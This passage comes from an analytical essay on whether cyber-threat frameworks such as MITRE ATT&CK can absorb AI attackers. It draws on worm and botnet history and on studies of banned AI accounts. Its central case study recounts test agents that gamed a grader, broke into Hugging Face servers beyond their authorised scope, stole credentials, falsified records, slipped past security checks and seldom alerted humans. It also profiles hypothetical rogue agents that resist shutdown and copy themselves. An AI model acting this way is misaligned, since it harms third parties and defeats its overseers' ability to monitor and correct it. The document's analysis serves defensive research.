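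But a catalogue may not list every operation that a computer permits. A chess program follows the same rules as a person and can still play a strong opening that appears in no book. Similarly, an agent that searches exhaustively may find a method of attack that no intruder has used and MITRE has never listed. A human could in principle have used the same method, since the computer permits it, so the new entry would not need to be about AI, but ATT&CK would still need to add it.

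The agencies' evidence so far is that agents do not often find such methods. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, that the danger was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale.

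### Speed and scale are quantities

Sending a false invoice to a thousand clerks is phishing, even if an AI agent writes each copy in two seconds. On the absorption view, speed and scale are attributes of an attack category, so defenders should update their estimates of both and keep the category, as a carmaker does when it re-rates the feasibility of an attack.

The NCSC's annual review is consistent with this. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In December it published a post with a more alarming title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which it says progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That is also compatible with the absorption view, because a risk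 calculation can change a great deal while the list of risks stays the same.

Attackers have automated their work before, so we have some history for testing whether existing frameworks can absorb AI attackers. Worms, botnets and rented ransomware each let a few people do far more damage than they could have by hand.

#### Worms

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. At first the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached roughly nine in ten of the vulnerable machines, so most of the spread could have been over before an administrator noticed it.

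The category was old, since Morris's program had also exploited flaws in network services. But defenders now needed protection in place beforehand, because they could no longer plan to notice a worm and then deal with it. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In 2004, after another damaging worm, the company began switching on the Windows firewall by default.

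Much of CISA's advice in 2026 would also have worked against the Slammer worm. The agency urges organisations to remove systems from the internet where they can, install patches promptly and divide their networks so that one compromised machine does not expose the rest. This is good evidence that existing frameworks can absorb AI attackers, because these measures do not depend on recognising the attacker.

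#### Botnets

A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that one person can control. In 2016 the Mirai botnet took over cameras and home routers by trying a list of factory-set passwords. One large attack that October flooded Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic and made Twitter and many other sites hard to reach.

The existing categories covered this as well. STRIDE had included denial of service since 1999, and logging in with a factory password is a use of valid credentials. But the usual response stopped working. A firm can block a single machine that floods its website, but blocking 100,000 addresses at one a minute would take 69 days. Victims had to buy much more capacity or send their traffic through a specialist company that could filter it.

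Here the number of machines did lead to a new distinction. Defenders call a denial-of-service attack *distributed* when it comes from many machines, because it requires a different response. ATT&CK handles the difference by listing botnets separately, among the resources that attackers acquire or compromise. The old category remained correct, but defenders also needed to know whether the attack came from many machines to choose a response.

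#### Rented ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Some gangs began renting their programs to other criminals, called affiliates, in return for a share of each ransom. Affiliates no longer had to write the software, which made this an earlier case of skill diffusion.

It also meant that when two firms found the same ransomware, they could no longer assume that the same people had broken into both. Analysts now often track the affiliates separately from the gang that wrote the ransomware. The Diamond Model can represent this, because one capability can be linked to many adversaries.

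Ransomware exposed a gap in ATT&CK, which had no Impact tactic until MITRE added one in 2019, nearly two years after the WannaCry worm encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers. But the gap came from what the attackers were trying to do, so a gang that did all its own work would have exposed it too.

#### What the history supports

None of the three needed a category for a non-human attacker. The claim that speed and scale are only quantities therefore holds up well for coverage, but less well for guidance. Slammer spread so fast that cleaning up afterwards was useless, and blocking single addresses failed once attacks came from enough machines.

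CISA's own alert contains a similar mixture. Besides the familiar advice, CISA tells organisations to watch for the bursts of activity and disabled security tools that suggest an agentic framework, to rehearse playbooks for incidents involving these frameworks, and to decide in advance who may carry out approved containment measures. A team has to recognise such an incident before it can use the right playbook, so in practice CISA is asking defenders to treat these intrusions as a separate type, at least during the response, even though it finds no new techniques in them. A supporter of absorption could reply that many firms also have a playbook for ransomware, and that this doesn't mean ATT&CK has failed.

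The comparison with older automation has a weakness, because worms, botnets and rented programs follow fixed instructions, while an agent chooses its next step. The frameworks coped with attacks becoming faster and more numerous, but that is little evidence about whether they can cope with software that makes the attacker's decisions.

### What MITRE has added for AI

The remaining argument is that the frameworks were built to be revised. When MITRE (2026) announced an advisory council for ATT&CK in February, it described the catalogue as "continuously refined through operational use". In April MITRE merged nine techniques for attacking industrial control systems into broader ones. Default passwords and hardcoded passwords, for example, both became forms of Insecure Credentials. In October it brought back a technique for attacking phones that it had last included in version 11.

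Two of the entries added in version 19 in April, Generate Content and Query Public AI Services, concern AI. MITRE fits the second into its existing structure by filing it under Reconnaissance, a tactic that predates version 19. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) defines the technique as asking a public AI service, such as a chatbot, for information that helps with an attack. An intruder might ask who works in a firm's accounts department, which software the firm uses or which business partner would make a believable sender for a false email.

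The entry's two examples are well-known groups. APT42, which researchers link to Iran, used language models to find official email addresses and research possible business partners. Kimsuky, a North Korean group, used them to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts to target. In both cases the AI provides information to people running an operation, so the entry covers AI-assisted attacks and does not describe an AI that chooses the steps.

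The entry also shows that a new category can improve coverage while giving defenders almost no new guidance. MITRE says defenders cannot easily prevent the technique, because attackers use it outside the defenders' networks, and that much of it is invisible to the target. It suggests focusing on related stages such as initial access. The pump firm can now assign the correct ATT&CK number to the intruder's chatbot questions, but it still has to rely on its mail filter.

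The next release, in October, changed the Enterprise matrix only slightly.

| Enterprise matrix | Version 19, April 2026 | Version 20, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 15 |
| Techniques | 222 | 227 |
| Sub-techniques | 475 | 479 |
| Mitigations | 44 | 44 |

MITRE's summary of the October release mentions "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the changes. Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, counts nine additions, which matches the five techniques and four sub-techniques in the table, and names AI prompt injection as one of them. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, a Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), also lists prompt injection, along with the removal of data by AI agents. A third addition in that report, the theft of app-specific passwords, is a way around login checks and is not specific to AI.

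In a prompt injection, the attacker manipulates an AI system by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as a web page or an email. Data removal by an agent comes closer to AI as an attacker, but this category describes a single action. It does not specify whether a person or the agent chose the data, or who planned the earlier steps.

Going by these descriptions, neither addition treats AI as the attacker's decision-maker. Those who think existing frameworks can absorb AI attackers can take this as a sign that no such entry is needed. A critic can answer that ATT&CK lists actions, and deciding what to do next is not an action on anyone's computer, so MITRE might never add an entry for it, however important it became.

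ATT&CK gained only five techniques in six months, which is modest evidence that existing frameworks can absorb AI attackers. We might expect faster growth if agents were producing many new kinds of behaviour. All five techniques fitted under existing tactics, and MITRE added no new mitigations to the Enterprise matrix. But MITRE's editors decide what deserves an entry, so the slow growth may partly reflect their caution. The unchanged list of mitigations could mean that the old defences work or, as with Query Public AI Services, that defenders can do little.

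### Can a framework that always adds a row be incomplete?

One objection to the claim that existing frameworks can absorb AI attackers is that no attack could disprove it. If an agent does something that ATT&CK cannot label, MITRE can add a label, and supporters can say that the framework has absorbed AI again.

They can reasonably answer that a classification should be easy to revise. Nickerson and colleagues include extendibility among the qualities of a good one. A catalogue of attacks that could not take new entries would be out of date within months, even without AI.

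The answer works only if people specify what they claim is complete. An investigator can check the claim that ATT&CK version 20 has a label for every step of this intrusion, and can find it false. Version 18 had no specific entry for asking a chatbot about a target, so ATT&CK was incomplete in that respect until April 2026. The claim that ATT&CK can be extended to cover any intrusion is much harder to refute, but a defender also learns much less from it. It is a prediction about MITRE's future work, and the pump firm has to defend itself with the current version.

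The delay can be long. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Sync Up With ATT&CK Sync!* says that MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year. If the releases are evenly spaced, a new technique waits three months on average for the next one, even if somebody reports it and MITRE accepts it immediately. The wait may be far longer in practice. Microsoft and OpenAI described Kimsuky's use of language models to find think tanks and experts in February 2024, about two years before MITRE created the entry. That delay probably did little harm, since the entry offers no direct defence. A similar delay would be more serious for a technique that defenders could have blocked.

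Revising the catalogue also makes more work for its users than for MITRE. The Center builds tools for moving to new versions because projects based on ATT&CK fall out of date with every release. When MITRE split Defense Evasion into two tactics in April, it had to publish guidance on the transition, and a firm that had filed its detection rules under the old tactic had to sort them between the new ones.

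How much work it takes to update a framework depends heavily on what kind of addition AI requires. Suppose the pump firm keeps a table of possible attackers with four rows: criminals, competitors, intelligence services and dishonest employees. The firm would do better to add a column recording whether a person or an agent chooses the steps of an attack than to add a fifth row called "AI agents". The row would be simpler to add, but a criminal gang that uses an agent would then belong in two rows, which breaks the rule that categories in one dimension should not overlap. The column is still a modest change, but the firm has to fill it in for every attacker already in the table, and it may not know the answer.

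Koch avoids the overlap by putting the risks in separate rows of a table. One row covers attackers who use agents to speed up their work, and another covers attacks on a company's own agents. The last row, "internal agents as risky actors", is the only one that does not need a human attacker. In this case, a company's legitimate agent causes damage because it has too much autonomy, ambiguous goals or weak safeguards, and Koch recommends human approval and limits on the agent's tools.

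## The case for a new kind of threat actor when no human directs the agent

The third position starts from the last row of Koch's table, where a company's own agent causes damage without any human attacker. Its supporters can accept that ATT&CK labels every step an agent takes, and that defenders can update their estimates of speed and scale. But they argue that, at the actor layer, the usual ways of describing an attacker stop working if nobody asked for an attack.

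### Directed and undirected agents

The term "autonomous attack" covers two situations that people in this debate often treat as one. A directed agent attacks because a person told it to, while an undirected agent attacks although nobody asked it to.

Suppose a rival of the pump firm tells an agent to steal the drawings for the next model. The rival is directing that agent, even if the agent picks every target and tool itself. Now suppose the rival only asks an agent to forecast the new pump's price, and the agent breaks into the file server because the drawings would improve the forecast. In this second case, the agent came up with the attack while doing a task the rival set. The pump firm's logs might look identical in both cases.

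An undirected agent can therefore have an owner and a task. Some cases fall in between, such as when an owner tells the agent to find out the price "whatever it takes".

CISA and the NCSC were writing about people who use agentic frameworks against their victims, so their finding that little has fundamentally changed applies to agents that a human directs. It may also hold for undirected agents, but that would need separate evidence.

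### Human assumptions in threat intelligence

Threat intelligence analysts study likely attackers so that defenders know what to expect. *Signals in the Noise*, published in June 2026 by a team at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, argues that analysts' frameworks assume a human adversary, such as a state, a criminal group or a dishonest employee. According to the paper, analysts take for granted that attackers have human motives, work on human timescales and face human limits on thought and organisation.

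Analysts rely on each of these assumptions. Motive helps them predict targets, because a criminal gang attacks where it can make money. They use timescale to judge how long they have to respond. Organisational limits give them leads, because people who run a large operation have to recruit, pay and buy from one another, and somebody may notice. An undirected agent has no ideology or associates to trace, but it does have what the paper calls a lineage, meaning the laboratory that built it, the training that shaped it and the deployment that let it act.

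The paper also warns that calling an AI system a "threat actor" can lead readers to credit it with human intentions. The team cites critics who compare such language to 1970s research that credited apes with more linguistic ability than the evidence supported. The team keeps the term because it gives analysts a shared structure. In this limited sense, an agent's "motive" can be whatever reason appears in its written reasoning and helps predict what it does next, whether or not the agent really wants anything.

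The team knew of no confirmed case, so it profiled hypothetical ones. In the more dramatic profile, an agent tries to avoid being shut down, copies itself to outside computers, and gathers money and computing power. One expert the team interviewed suggested instead that the first rogue agents might behave strangely or irrationally, and another described an agent with the skill of a state-level attacker pursuing something insignificant. A real case occurred within three weeks, and it looked more like these experts' predictions than the dramatic profile.

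### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws by running tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

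According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards turned off.

The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated grader would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. So they looked for information about the grader, which many hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI had never set up such a check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the answers they already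 had.

The investigators used an AI model to sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
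| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are rough. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, worked mostly on dates that the company had chosen, and did not have time to check the labels in detail. Their analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. But at 97 out of 100, the labels would have to be badly wrong for the grader not to have been a major motive.

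Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one reasoned. This rarely changed what the agents did, though a few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

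No human ordered the attack, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know it was happening. But people at OpenAI had made decisions that allowed it. According to OpenAI's account, an alert on 27 June led staff to agents using an internal system as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In early July the company found that agents had taken control of that system. It made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. It now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

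### Filling in an actor profile

An actor profile typically records an attacker's sponsor, goals and resources, along with how analysts can identify it and what might deter it. The table gives these details for the freelancer a rival pump maker might hire and for the agents at Hugging Face.

| Field | Hired freelancer | Agents at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The rival, which orders the theft and pays for it | OpenAI paid for the computing, but nobody ordered the attack |
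| Motive | The fee | Mainly a passing grade |
| Resources | The freelancer's skill, tools and time | Computing budgets set by OpenAI, and whatever the agents shared |
| Attribution | Payments, habits and contacts may lead to a person | Technical traces led to OpenAI |
| Response to deterrence | May give up if arrest becomes likely | Legal threats had no hold, and a feared penalty led to concealment |

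The sponsor field fails most clearly. A sponsor normally pays for an attack and wants it to happen. OpenAI paid for this attack but didn't want it, so an analyst who wrote "OpenAI" in the field might look for a commercial motive for stealing from Hugging Face. Leaving the field blank would also mislead, because a blank usually means the sponsor is unknown, and here investigators know there wasn't one.

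Investigators can fill in the motive field in unusual detail because they can read the agents' reasoning, but that motive would have been little help in anticipating the attack. The pump firm can guess who might attack it by asking who would pay for its drawings. Hugging Face hosted data from similar tests, so the agents did not choose it at random, but it could hardly have predicted that hundreds of agents would break in to learn about a check that did not exist. Some agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting.

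The resources field still works, because money, infrastructure and time, three of Zhang's attributes, all apply. Unusually, the operator could take everything away at once. The police would have to arrest nearly every member of a human gang simultaneously to have the same effect. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think some outside process probably ended the runs.

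Attribution also partly worked. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. This took four days, while analysts can take months to name a human group, but it depended on OpenAI, the agents' operator, investigating itself.

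It is harder to say what the attacker was. It could be the experimental model, the 700 agents, or the group they formed, which Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes as a sprawling hierarchy with its own management rules. Analysts track human groups because the same people tend to come back. But on 19 July, new agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal system.

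In other ways, the group behaved more like a human one. Agents handed out assignments, ignored one another's requests to wait and, in one case, accidentally impersonated another agent. *Signals in the Noise* says an autonomous agent violates every assumption about human attackers, including the one about organisational limits. These agents organised themselves far faster than people could, but they still had trouble coordinating.

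Prison and dismissal don't deter an agent that stops running when its task ends, and some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The agents did respond to one penalty, since they expected the grader to fail cheats and put a great deal of effort into hiding their cheating.

Changing an agent's instructions may work better than threatening it. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that running a model with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Only the operator can make that change, so a victim has to rely on blocking access. Hugging Face did this on 13 July, and the remaining agents could no longer use their stolen credentials.

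A separate category would therefore have made little difference to Hugging Face during the attack, when it had to shut out the intruders whoever they were. It would have been more useful afterwards, because a victim of undirected agents needs to find the operator quickly and ask it to switch the agents off, whereas a victim of a criminal gang can go to the police and prepare for the gang's return.

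The case also answers the objection that a taxonomy should not contain empty categories, and it may not be isolated. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported similar cases, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. But the best-documented example comes from one company's test with safeguards off, so it is weak evidence about how often ordinary agents will attack.

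### Insiders, accidents and responsible developers

Critics of the third position can say that existing categories already cover undirected agents, but the insider category, for instance, covers only half of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. An insider is someone who misuses access that an organisation gave them, and *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) presents a classification for AI insiders that Google DeepMind built on top of ATT&CK. The category fits what happened inside OpenAI, where agents had begun to leave one another messages in May using credentials the company had issued to them. It doesn't fit what happened at Hugging Face, where the same agents were outsiders.

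It also fits awkwardly with the second imaginary agent in *Signals in the Noise*, which an institution deploys to manage something like military supplies. This agent never exceeds its access, but it pursues efficiency so single-mindedly that its decisions gradually stop serving the institution, while its explanations keep satisfying its overseers. There is no break-in to investigate, and perhaps no single incident. The institution would have to judge whether the agent's work still served its purpose, which it could not learn by searching for misused passwords.

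Another possibility is to treat such cases as accidents. STRIDE already allows for threats without malice, and OpenAI calls its agents' actions unintended. The causes OpenAI describes resemble those of an industrial accident. During training, models had sometimes received rewards after cheating or probing systems they were not meant to touch, which reinforced the habit. Then the test gave them tasks they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. METR also borrows its proposed remedy from accident investigation. It wants independent researchers to find out what "motives" lay behind serious incidents and how training produced them.

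But the Hugging Face agents adapted to the defenses against them, which an accident does not do. They looked for ways around automated security checks, and one gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. Calling the incident an accident is therefore more useful to the developer, which has to prevent the next one, than to the victim, which has to remove intruders.

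A stronger reply is that the developer is the responsible actor. OpenAI built the agents, ran the test and had the power to stop it, so we can hold the company responsible without inventing a new kind of attacker. Similarly, we hold a dog's owner responsible when the dog bites someone, even though the dog did the biting.

However, defenders still need to know about the agent itself. A profile of OpenAI's products, finances and competitors would not have told Hugging Face what the intruders would try next. The reply also works only if the developer can be found and can stop the agent. The Hugging Face agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and by 25 July the company had shut down the experimental model entirely. A developer could not have shut down an openly available model that someone else had downloaded and was running. *Signals in the Noise* predicts that attribution will get even harder if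 an agent acquires computers of its own.

The last reply is that the agents' actions may still fit the existing categories. OpenAI says that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and recommends familiar protections such as strong authentication and segmented networks. In the same report, it tells organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. Supporters of a new actor category can accept both statements, because the first concerns what attackers do and the second concerns who or what they are.

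Some of them also want new action categories. *Signals in the Noise* suggests adding a tactic to ATT&CK called Capability Concealment, for a system that gives its overseers plausible explanations while hiding what it is doing. The Hugging Face case only partly supports this. At least 96 transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, but all the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. The agents' reasoning was almost always about fooling the automated grader, and only rarely about deceiving people. ATT&CK's Stealth tactic might stretch to cover this behaviour, but it describes intruders hiding from the organisation they have broken into, while these agents were mostly hiding from the grader.

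## Whether recorded AI-enabled attacks fit the existing categories

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how an actor profile can fail, but one incident cannot show how often attackers who use AI do things that the existing categories miss. That requires sorting many cases by the same method. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) did this for 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 observations of what the account holders used Claude for, and found an ATT&CK category for every one.

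This is the largest mapping of AI-enabled attacks to ATT&CK so far, and both sides of the debate can cite it. The full mapping supports the view that existing frameworks can absorb AI attackers. But Guru and colleagues also found that the number of techniques an attacker used barely distinguished risky accounts from the rest, and they want MITRE to add categories.

### From banned accounts to ATT&CK techniques

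Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. Guru and colleagues chose these 832 from the accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse that year because they knew enough about each one to map its activity to ATT&CK. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary, and matched them to ATT&CK version 18, then the current version.

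Suppose someone had asked Claude to write the program hidden in the pump firm's false invoice, disguise its code, and switch off the clerk's antivirus software. The summary would describe three requests, and the extraction would label them as Malware Development, Obfuscated Files or Information, and Impair Defenses.

The 13,873 observations average nearly 17 per account, and the median account had 16 distinct techniques. Each technique therefore seems to be counted once per account, however often the account holder used it. If so, an agent that tried a thousand passwords is counted the same as a person who tried ten.

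The accounts used all 14 tactics and 482 of the 815 techniques and sub-techniques (about 59%) in version 18's Enterprise and Mobile matrices. Enterprise techniques made up 99% of the observations. The table gives the share of accounts that used AI for some of the main categories.

| ATT&CK category | What it covers | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (tactic) | Avoiding or weakening security tools | 84.4% |
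| Develop Capabilities | Building attack tools, nearly always malware | 69.0% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information | Disguising code so that scanners miss it | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System | Collecting files from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses | Disabling or bypassing security software | 54.9% |
| Process Injection | Running malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
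| Lateral Movement (tactic) | Moving to other machines in the network | 6.5% |

Most account holders used Claude to prepare attacks. Four tactics used late in an intrusion (impact, exfiltration, privilege escalation and lateral movement) together made up only 8.7% of observations. Attacks on cloud services and on Active Directory, the Windows system that manages a company's accounts, were also less common than one would expect from their importance in real intrusions.

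These figures describe requests to Claude, not intrusions. Somebody who wrote malware with Claude may have moved through the victim's network by hand, or with another company's model. Anthropic may also have banned some people before they got that far.

The mix of techniques changed a little between the first and second six months of the year. Account Discovery (finding out which accounts exist on a compromised system) rose by 8.9% and Automated Exfiltration by 6.2%, while Develop Capabilities fell by 12% and Phishing by 8.6%. Account holders were asking for slightly more help inside networks and slightly less help preparing attacks, but the median number of techniques stayed at 16.

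### Why full coverage was partly built in

A mapping found a category for all 13,873 observations, but this is weaker evidence of coverage than it appears because the method made a much lower total unlikely.

One reason is that Guru and colleagues left out accounts they couldn't describe in enough detail to map. Investigators probably find it easier to describe familiar behaviour in detail than behaviour nobody has seen before, so this choice may have excluded strange behaviour unintentionally.

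The extraction matters more, because the researchers were looking for techniques in the summaries and may never have recorded behaviour that matched none. For example, if an agent at the pump firm fails to open the file server, reads the error message and decides to try the backup server instead, an analyst can record the login to the backup server as Remote Services. The decision has no ATT&CK entry, so it isn't counted as an observation, and the share of observations that fit ATT&CK stays at 100%.

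Guru and colleagues say that ATT&CK has no ID for an AI that orchestrates a whole attack or changes course in real time, and they saw both in their highest-scoring case. Neither behaviour lowered the study's coverage figure. To measure coverage properly, the researchers would have had to count everything the account holders did, including behaviour without an ATT&CK ID, and they published no such count.

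MITRE's later additions support the same conclusion. All 832 account holders were using a public AI service, and some used it for reconnaissance. MITRE gave such reconnaissance its own entry, Query Public AI Services, only after the study period ended, yet the mapping to version 18 was complete without it. SCYTHE, a company that sells attack-simulation software, says this and other additions in version 19 reflect attackers' use of AI in documented operations.

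Broader entries in the older taxonomies may already have covered these questions to chatbots, but coverage depends heavily on how broad the categories are. The Develop Capabilities entry fits 574 accounts partly because it includes almost any attack tool someone might build.

A category can fit an attack and still be too broad. MITRE has since split Defense Evasion, the largest tactic in the study, into two. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its security software, explains that the split also reorganised Impair Defenses, a technique that more than half of the accounts had used. The old tactic combined hiding from security software with disabling it. Defenders may notice these in different ways, since a monitoring tool that suddenly stops reporting is itself a warning, while well-disguised malware leaves everything looking normal.

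The data support a narrower claim much better, that most of what these people asked for was familiar. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual publication from the American telecoms company Verizon, tested this on 793 of the accounts Anthropic had banned. For each technique, Verizon's analysts counted how many of the malicious programs and attack tools listed in ATT&CK used it. They called a technique rare if only one did, or none.

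The median observation involved a technique with 55 known examples. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a rare technique, such as tampering with UEFI, the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

Verizon's test is good evidence that AI has not yet given attackers many exotic methods. It can't rule out methods missing from ATT&CK because, as Verizon's analysts note, they could only study techniques within the existing taxonomy. "Rare" in the test therefore refers to uncommon techniques that ATT&CK already lists.

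### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues devised a separate measure of how dangerous each account was to test whether the categories distinguish more dangerous accounts from less dangerous ones. This measure, the AI Risk Enablement Score, runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical sophistication, matches with threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
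| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model that can do much to enable the harm, and an interface that can automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Claude graded technical sophistication from the account's prompts and use of tools. Anthropic's safety classifiers and investigators supplied the points for impact.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, but Guru and colleagues add them. Suppose someone with obvious criminal intent uses Claude to write working malware, and Anthropic bans the account before anyone identifies a victim. The account might get 30 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact. Adding gives 55 and multiplying gives zero, so adding is better suited to a company that wants to catch such people early. The disadvantage is that the total only ranks accounts by how concerning their misuse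 of AI is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

That is a reasonable measure for an AI company, but not quite the one a victim would want, because an expert who needs little help from Claude could get a modest score and still be very dangerous to the pump firm.

### Which categories separate riskier accounts

Breadth turned out to be a poor guide. The number of techniques an account used correlated with its risk score at r = 0.27. Technical sophistication did hardly better, at r = 0.28, after the researchers had taken it out of the score so that they were not comparing it with itself. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for:

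0.27² ≈ 0.073 and 0.28² ≈ 0.078

Each measure accounts for less than 8% of the variation in risk. Some low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques, about as many as the highest-scoring campaign. The number of techniques also varied little with skill. According to Anthropic's companion summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled account holders used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

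The true relationships may be somewhat stronger than the measured ones. Everyone in the sample had already done enough to be worth banning and documenting, and correlations tend to shrink in a group selected this way. Height, for example, matters a great deal in basketball but is a much weaker guide to who is best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Errors in Claude's grading of sophistication would further weaken the correlation involving sophistication.

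Some individual categories were better at distinguishing high-risk accounts. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues found no other marker nearly as strong. Web shells (programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely), credential dumping and three other techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts. Evasion and spearphishing were about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts.

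This is a point in favour of the existing framework, because analysts can learn something from ATT&CK as it stands if they look at which techniques were used and give more weight to those used inside a network. They learn little from counting techniques.

The ten-point gap for lateral movement is still less impressive than it sounds, because so few accounts are on one side of it. If a fraction p of accounts has some feature, and those accounts score d points higher on average than the rest, the feature accounts for this share of the variation:

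p(1 − p)d² / σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, which Guru and colleagues do not give. If lateral movement appears in 6.5% of accounts, with their reported gap of 10.5 points and an assumed σ of 12, the share is just under 5%, smaller than the share for the number of techniques. Lateral movement is therefore a useful warning sign when it appears, but its absence does little to distinguish among the other 778 accounts.

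Most of the accounts that used lateral movement were probably rated medium or low risk, because Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of accounts (at most seven out of 793) as high or critical risk in the slightly smaller set that Verizon used. With so few accounts at the top, any claim about what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers is based on very few cases.

### Patterns that the score may have created

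The scoring rules could partly explain any link between autonomy and high scores in these results. They give the most interface points to Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic coding tool, and to the API, which lets other software send requests to Claude. Attackers who want an agent to work by itself will normally use one of these.

The results count against the simplest version of this worry. Accounts that used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. If the interface points drove the scores, the chat accounts should have scored lower. Either the extra points are few, or chat users made up for them elsewhere in the score. Since 80% of the account holders used Claude Code, its use can hardly explain why some of them scored much higher than others.

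But the choice of interface is a crude measure of autonomy. One person may use Claude Code and approve every command, while another lets it run all night. The score also includes points for how much the model could contribute to the harm and for consequences that follow from the AI's involvement. Someone who hands more of an attack to Claude can score higher on both, whatever the interface. The finding therefore removes most of the concern about the interface points, but not about the score as a whole.

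The result for lateral movement has a similar problem. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells carry the highest "per-actor risk weight" in their scoring. This could mean that the score gives extra points for those activities, which would make the higher average partly circular, or only that accounts with those activities ended up with high scores, which would be a real finding.

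The researchers checked for circularity once, by removing technical sophistication from the score. The top six accounts kept their order, and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96), so the ranking does not depend on Claude's judgement of people's skill. They did not report a version without the points for AI's contribution, which would be a more relevant check on the claim about autonomy.

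### The rise in riskier accounts

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. If each half contained about 400 accounts, chance is very unlikely to explain a change that large. Few accounts were rated high or critical, so nearly all of the rise must have been a shift from low to medium.

The number of techniques per account did not change, so an analyst who tracked only that number would have missed the rise. If the rise is real, this is further evidence that the number of techniques is a poor way to tell accounts apart.

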